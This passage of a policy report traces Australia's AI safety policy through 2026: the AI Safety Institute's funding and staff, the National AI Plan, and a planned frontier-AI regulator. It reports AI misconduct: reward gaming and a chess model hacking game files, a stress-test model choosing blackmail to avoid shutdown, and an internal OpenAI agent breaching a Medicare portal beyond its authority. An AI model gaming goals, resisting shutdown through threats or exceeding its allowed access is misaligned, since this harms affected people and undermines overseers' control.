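Ayres would not give a budget that day. A week later, ministers announced $29.9 million, MLex reported in *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025). The research centre ADM+S later put the figure at $29.4 million over four years. That is a little over $7 million a year, just below the range Good Ancestors had proposed in January. Singapore's institute has about $11 million a year and Canada's about $10 million. The British institute spends £66 million a year and employs more than 100 technical staff.

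Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) welcomed the news with conditions. Noetel wanted a leader who focused on frontier AI and had credibility in Silicon Valley, because the institute would have to negotiate with AI companies for access to their models. Alexander Saeri, who co-wrote the 2024 survey with Noetel, wanted enough money to attract scarce staff and pay for computing power for testing. Saeri also wanted the institute to focus on risks "likely to cause severe or even catastrophic harm" and leave other AI problems to others.

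The government met these conditions only in part. The budget was small, and a week later the government's plan gave the institute a broad mission. The institute would study both "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and the way developers build it, and "downstream" harms to people who use AI or are affected by it. The downstream work could easily take most of a small staff's time, since it includes helping every existing regulator with its AI problems. The coalition had asked for an independent institute, but this one would sit inside a department that also promotes AI adoption, a conflict Sadler had warned the Senate committee about.

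Sadler said the institute "wouldn't have happened" without the people who signed letters, made submissions and contacted politicians. Many others had also asked for one, including, by the coalition's own account, the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, the Business Council of Australia, Prevention United and other youth groups, and the Tech Policy Design Institute. The independent MP Kate Chaney (2025) wanted an independent and well-resourced institute, and Microsoft had expressed support for the idea to the Senate committee in 2024. The unions, which had campaigned for a broader response to AI, were also pleased, according to ACTU's *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute* (2025). Because support was so wide and foreign governments were already running institutes, it's difficult to say what difference the letter made.

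### The National AI Plan

The coalition's second demand failed a week later, when the government released its National AI Plan on 2 December. The plan's three goals were to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. On safety, the government would rely on existing laws and leave each regulator responsible for AI in its own field. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), doesn't mention mandatory guardrails or an AI Act, even to reject them. The law firm MinterEllison told clients in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that there would be neither, and Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, called it "a major reversal".

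Ayres had to defend the reversal on television that day. In *Interview with Kieran Gilbert, Sky News*, he argued that an "omnibus giant piece of legislation" would blur accountability between regulators. Asked in *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, ABC 7.30* what had persuaded the government that Australians could do without tougher rules, he replied that the technology was evolving and that this was "the safest option". He also conceded that the institute would only advise and that regulators would keep the power to act. Charlton had already given another reason at the November press conference, saying that any rules written then would be out of date within a year.

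Clear accountability helps only if a regulator covers the harm, and Sadler complained that none did for general-purpose models. Charlton's point is a good reason not to write today's technical details into law, but it is a weak argument against a general duty to test models before release, because the tests can be updated without changing the duty.

The Productivity Commission made a more careful case against the guardrails in its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), which came out after the plan and welcomed the move away from them. The commission objected that the guardrails would apply to all high-risk uses before anyone had checked what existing laws covered. It also worried that the government might class every general-purpose model above some unspecified technical threshold as high risk, which could include ordinary tools like ChatGPT and Claude. Finally, it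 complained that the guardrails regulated processes, such as testing and risk planning, and so did not directly prevent harm.

The coalition could answer that ChatGPT and Claude run on frontier models, so covering them was the purpose. The complaint about processes is reasonable for something like a biased hiring tool, where a court can punish the outcome and compensate the victim. But it doesn't hold for a catastrophe, where the law has to act beforehand because there might be nobody left to sue and no sum large enough to pay.

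The commission did allow for exceptions, noting that Australia sets design rules for imported cars because general laws could not deal adequately with design defects. Kim had used the same example to argue for an AI Act, and Sadler had compared making Australian businesses responsible for flaws in foreign models to telling drivers to install their own airbags. Both sides therefore accept that some products need their own design rules, but they differ on whether a frontier model is like a car, which only its maker can fix, or like a general tool that the law should judge by its uses.

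Other experts were also split. In Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia defended the government, arguing that a legal definition of AI would almost inevitably include ordinary software. Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney argued that existing laws had already failed to protect industries such as news from digital platforms, and he doubted that they would cover AI.

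The government left open the possibility of legislation. Ayres told Gilbert that he didn't rule it out, and the government promised in the plan that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if Australia needed more regulation. In *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing*, Ayres was later asked about the prime minister's promise to legislate national standards for AI.

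## The institute at work and the promise of a regulator in 2026

Ayres had promised that the AI Safety Institute would start work early in 2026. In April his department was still holding information sessions for unions, industry groups and community advocates about setting it up, but by July the institute was testing frontier models. Charlton told researchers in Sydney that month, in a speech titled *AI Safety Forum*, that testing had begun in the institute's first month of operations.

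### Staff, access and money

Kate Conroy, whom Weatherall described as a philosopher and air force reservist, runs the institute. Paul Salmon, who had signed the coalition's 2025 letter, joined in July to lead its safety science research. Charlton said the team also included people who had worked at Google DeepMind and at the British institute, but he didn't give a headcount.

Until Parliament passes a law, the institute depends on the goodwill of AI companies for access to unreleased models. The institute's *About us* page mentions memorandums of understanding with frontier AI labs but doesn't name the labs or give the terms. Noetel had wanted a leader who could negotiate good terms, but outsiders can't tell whether the institute got them.

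In May Australia also signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes that give its institute access to their testing methods, expertise and intelligence on advanced systems. Australian researchers have contributed to tests organised by an international network of such bodies. One exercise covered how AI works in different languages. Another covered whether AI agents (systems that pursue a goal with little supervision) leak data, commit fraud or create cyber threats.

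Charlton described two research projects. In one, the institute and the Gradient Institute, an Australian research group, are studying what happens when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared this to traffic, where every driver can follow the rules and still end up in a jam. A malicious instruction can also pass from agent to agent, and no single organisation can see the whole network. CSIRO leads the other, on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. Its researchers are exploring how humans can oversee and check capable systems at scale. Charlton expected results before the end of the year.

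Both projects concern the severe risks that Saeri wanted the institute to focus on. But Conroy told the Sydney forum that the institute would also address immediate harms, especially to the most vulnerable people, whereas Saeri had wanted it to leave those to others. Good Ancestors had asked 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy about this choice in late 2025. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that 58.2% wanted the institute to work on both kinds of problem, 30.6% preferred catastrophic risks and 11.2% preferred broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Conroy's plan is therefore closer than Saeri's to the majority view in the charity's poll, although respondents could choose both more easily because the question didn't ask them to split a small budget.

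However, more than half of the poll's respondents said they wouldn't take a job at the institute if its budget was less than $10 million a year, and 90% said an overly bureaucratic culture would put them off. The institute has about $7.5 million a year and is part of a government department. Some well-qualified people joined anyway, but without a headcount it's hard to say how many others were put off.

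Weatherall reported strong support at the Sydney forum for a much bigger budget. Britain had set aside about A$460 million for its institute in a single spending review, roughly 15 times Australia's four-year total. OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, which is more per day than the Australian institute's whole four-year budget, but testing a model costs far less than inventing one. Singapore is a fairer benchmark. Its institute's budget is almost 50% larger than Australia's, though it has less than a quarter of the population.

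### The reply to the Senate

On 1 April, the Australian Government responded to the Senate committee's final report, about sixteen months after it was published. The committee's majority had recommended a dedicated AI Act. Ministers answered that existing laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI and that the institute "will not be a regulator".

The reply disappointed Jay, the engineer who had warned the senators in 2024 that AI could kill everyone. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay welcomed the institute but argued that the government had ignored the two most important risks. One was that people would use capable models to engineer a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure. The other was that AI systems might learn to evade human control, perhaps within two to five years, after which their values would shape the future more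 than humans would.

Jay was a little unfair about misuse. The government said that AI would almost certainly "amplify and reshape" national security risks, and that the Department of Home Affairs was coordinating a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, though it gave the group only half a sentence. Jay's complaint about loss of control is stronger. The government promised to test frontier models for safety, but Jay found nothing in the reply about how to align AI systems with moral values, or about pausing their development if nobody can align them.

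Jay also pointed out that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was in Canberra on the day of the reply, telling the government that the cyber and biological risks were serious. Anthropic was giving its tools to cyber defenders before releasing them more widely. Jay thought this sensible, but said governments worldwide had failed by letting public safety depend on the voluntary good behaviour of private companies.

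### Charlton against a single regulator

Charlton said on 5 May that the government had not created one regulator for AI, because the technology would be embedded in "every single part of our economy", according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). The institute would identify new risks, and the government would assign each one to an existing agency.

That works well for a medical device or a hiring tool, but badly for a frontier model that deceives its testers, because such a model isn't a medical, workplace or consumer problem until it does harm in one of those fields. Sadler made much the same complaint in 2025.

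Charlton's July speech made the gap harder to ignore. He gave three examples to support his warning about "cheating, deceiving" AI systems. In 2016 OpenAI rewarded a system with points in a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles collecting them without finishing the race. In 2025 a leading model that was losing at chess hacked the files that stored the positions of the pieces. In an AI lab's stress test, a model discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down, and it chose blackmail in 96% of trials. Charlton cautioned that the blackmail test was an engineered simulation and that nobody had observed such behaviour in the real world.

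Much like the coalition, Charlton argued that governments had to respond to risks "we cannot yet fully evidence", because by the time the evidence was undeniable it might be too late to get ahead of them. The 2023 letter had asked Husic to do this. Charlton also compared AI to flying, as the coalition had in 2025, saying "We do not let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification." But aviation has a regulator that can ground an aircraft. In the same speech, Charlton defended leaving AI to existing regulators, with new powers where necessary, arguing that they already understood their sectors and could act faster.

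Critics wanted more regulation, but not always the kind the coalition proposed. Independent MP Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) called the government's approach "hands-off" and pressed for a digital duty of care, which would make technology companies anticipate and prevent harm from their products. Chaney didn't necessarily want one comprehensive AI Act. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, thought existing laws were insufficient but didn't mind whether the new protections came in one Act or several.

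### National standards and safety priorities

Albanese changed course on 15 July, announcing national standards for AI in a speech at the University of Sydney. A new Office of AI in his department would draft the standards, and the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Much of the early detail was about data centres and copyright. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese promised that no company would train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control.

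The ministers then announced their AI safety priorities on 20 July. Henry Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, listed them as a digital duty of care, further privacy reform, safety at work, consumer protection and a framework for automated decisions in government. The consumer risks included surveillance pricing, where a seller uses personal data to set each customer's price. Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities* reported that Leigh, the assistant minister who lectured on extinction that year, would lead the consumer law work.

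These were almost all everyday harms. Charlton had said earlier in the month that good policy should consider both everyday harms and frontier risks, without neglecting one for the other. The ministers' main measure on frontier risks was the institute they had already set up. Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

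### An agent in the Medicare portal

When Charlton urged people to act while such behaviour was "still confined to the testing lab", it had already occurred outside the lab, but nobody in the Australian government knew. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on the public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It broke in after failing to get unpublished data from another health agency, and took both public and non-public files. The Guardian reported that the agent also reached three other systems that month, according to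 Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

The direct harm was small. Albanese said the agent had obtained no personal details and called the incident "minor" for privacy. The delay in reporting it was worse. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, but the company waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, and used an address for tip-offs from the public. The government was responsible for some of the delay, because staff took almost 36 hours to notice the message and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute.

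The theft of some health statistics is very weak evidence that AI could cause extinction. In 2023 Miller called it speculative that an AI agent would develop its own goals and seize physical resources, and this agent did neither. Like the model that cheated at chess, it pursued the goal it already had by means nobody had authorised, though this time the system it broke into belonged to a government.

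The breach also exposed a weakness in requiring models to be tested before release, a common proposal for AI laws that Husic's mandatory guardrails included. OpenAI hadn't released this agent, so a law that applies only when a model goes on sale would not have covered it.

### The plan for a regulator

The government commissioned a rapid review in September. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations and published them, but not the findings. Some of the recommendations only ask the government to look into a change. For example, the reviewers asked it to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents and to explore changes to criminal law.

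Albanese went further the same day. He announced a safety regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies that operate in Australia, which So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, set out. Companies would have to:

- keep their models secure throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce serious risks
- tell the government quickly about incidents
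- let independent assessors examine their models
- publish safety and security frameworks and keep to them
- adapt as standards and rules change

Because the security duty covers development, it could apply to an unreleased agent like the one in June. Companies would have to report incidents including "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026). But when a reporter asked whether the June breach would have been illegal under the new laws, Albanese didn't answer directly.

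The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, gave a good reason for making companies report quickly. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his claim that AI has cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. OpenAI sent its email 29 days after documenting the breach. If Burke's figure is even roughly right, a warning that late is of little use to anyone trying to fix a flaw before others find it.

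Marles said the AI Safety Institute would do the independent testing. This could give the institute a legal right to examine models, a large gain over the goodwill it now relies on, but it would also mean much more work. With about $7.5 million a year, the institute can't examine every frontier company's models in depth and do its other jobs unless the government gives it more money or lets private assessors do some of the testing.

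The government has promised significant penalties but has not named any amounts. Walsh doubted that fines would work, because the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and wanted the people in charge to be criminally liable. A fine set as a share of worldwide revenue would partly address his concern, since it would grow with the company. The reviewers suggested considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. Burke supported the idea, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

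OpenAI, which had apologised for the breach and its slow response, said it would work with the government on the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. That meant attracting the computers that train models, and Arabia named copyright licensing as the main barrier. Companies with expensive data centres in Australia would find it harder to ignore an Australian regulator, but the government could also put pressure on companies by making access to Australian customers conditional on obeying the rules. Loosening copyright would also be hard to reconcile with Albanese's promise to artists in July.

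As of early December 2026, Australia has no AI safety regulator and no bill before Parliament to create one. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported on 20 November that the government planned more consultation before drafting the legislation. On 1 December, Information Age still expected the legislation in 2027.

### How the plan compares with the coalition's Act

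The Act that the coalition asked for in 2025 would cover far more people than the government's plan, because it would apply to high-risk uses of AI as well as general-purpose models. The government's six duties would apply only to frontier AI companies, which EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) describes as developers of the most advanced models. An employer that uses a biased hiring program would have new duties under the coalition's Act, but would be subject only to existing law under the government's plan.

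The difference is smaller for catastrophic risk, because the most dangerous capabilities will usually appear first in frontier models. Open-weight models are the main exception. Once a company has published one, anyone can remove its safeguards, and a duty on the original developer does little about how others then use it.

The narrower plan also avoids one of the Productivity Commission's objections to the guardrails, because it doesn't cover every high-risk use. It resembles the division of labour Sadler proposed in 2025, in which existing regulators would keep their own fields and a new body would take charge of general-purpose models. Ministers can therefore say they have added to their approach of relying on existing regulators rather than abandoned it, although in May Charlton was explaining why a single AI regulator was unnecessary.

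The coalition was less visible in 2026. Its latest known open letter went to Ayres in May 2025. It isn't clear whether it wrote another or gave evidence to the joint committee, where OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the breach. Good Ancestors' poll about the institute appeared in the press in January. In November, Bot Mutiny reported Walsh's reaction to the planned regulator, So reported Arabia's and OpenAI's, and EconoTimes quoted Michael Duffy, a Monash University academic who thought the potential harm from AI "could be quite significant". None of them quoted Sadler, though that may only reflect whom reporters chose to call.
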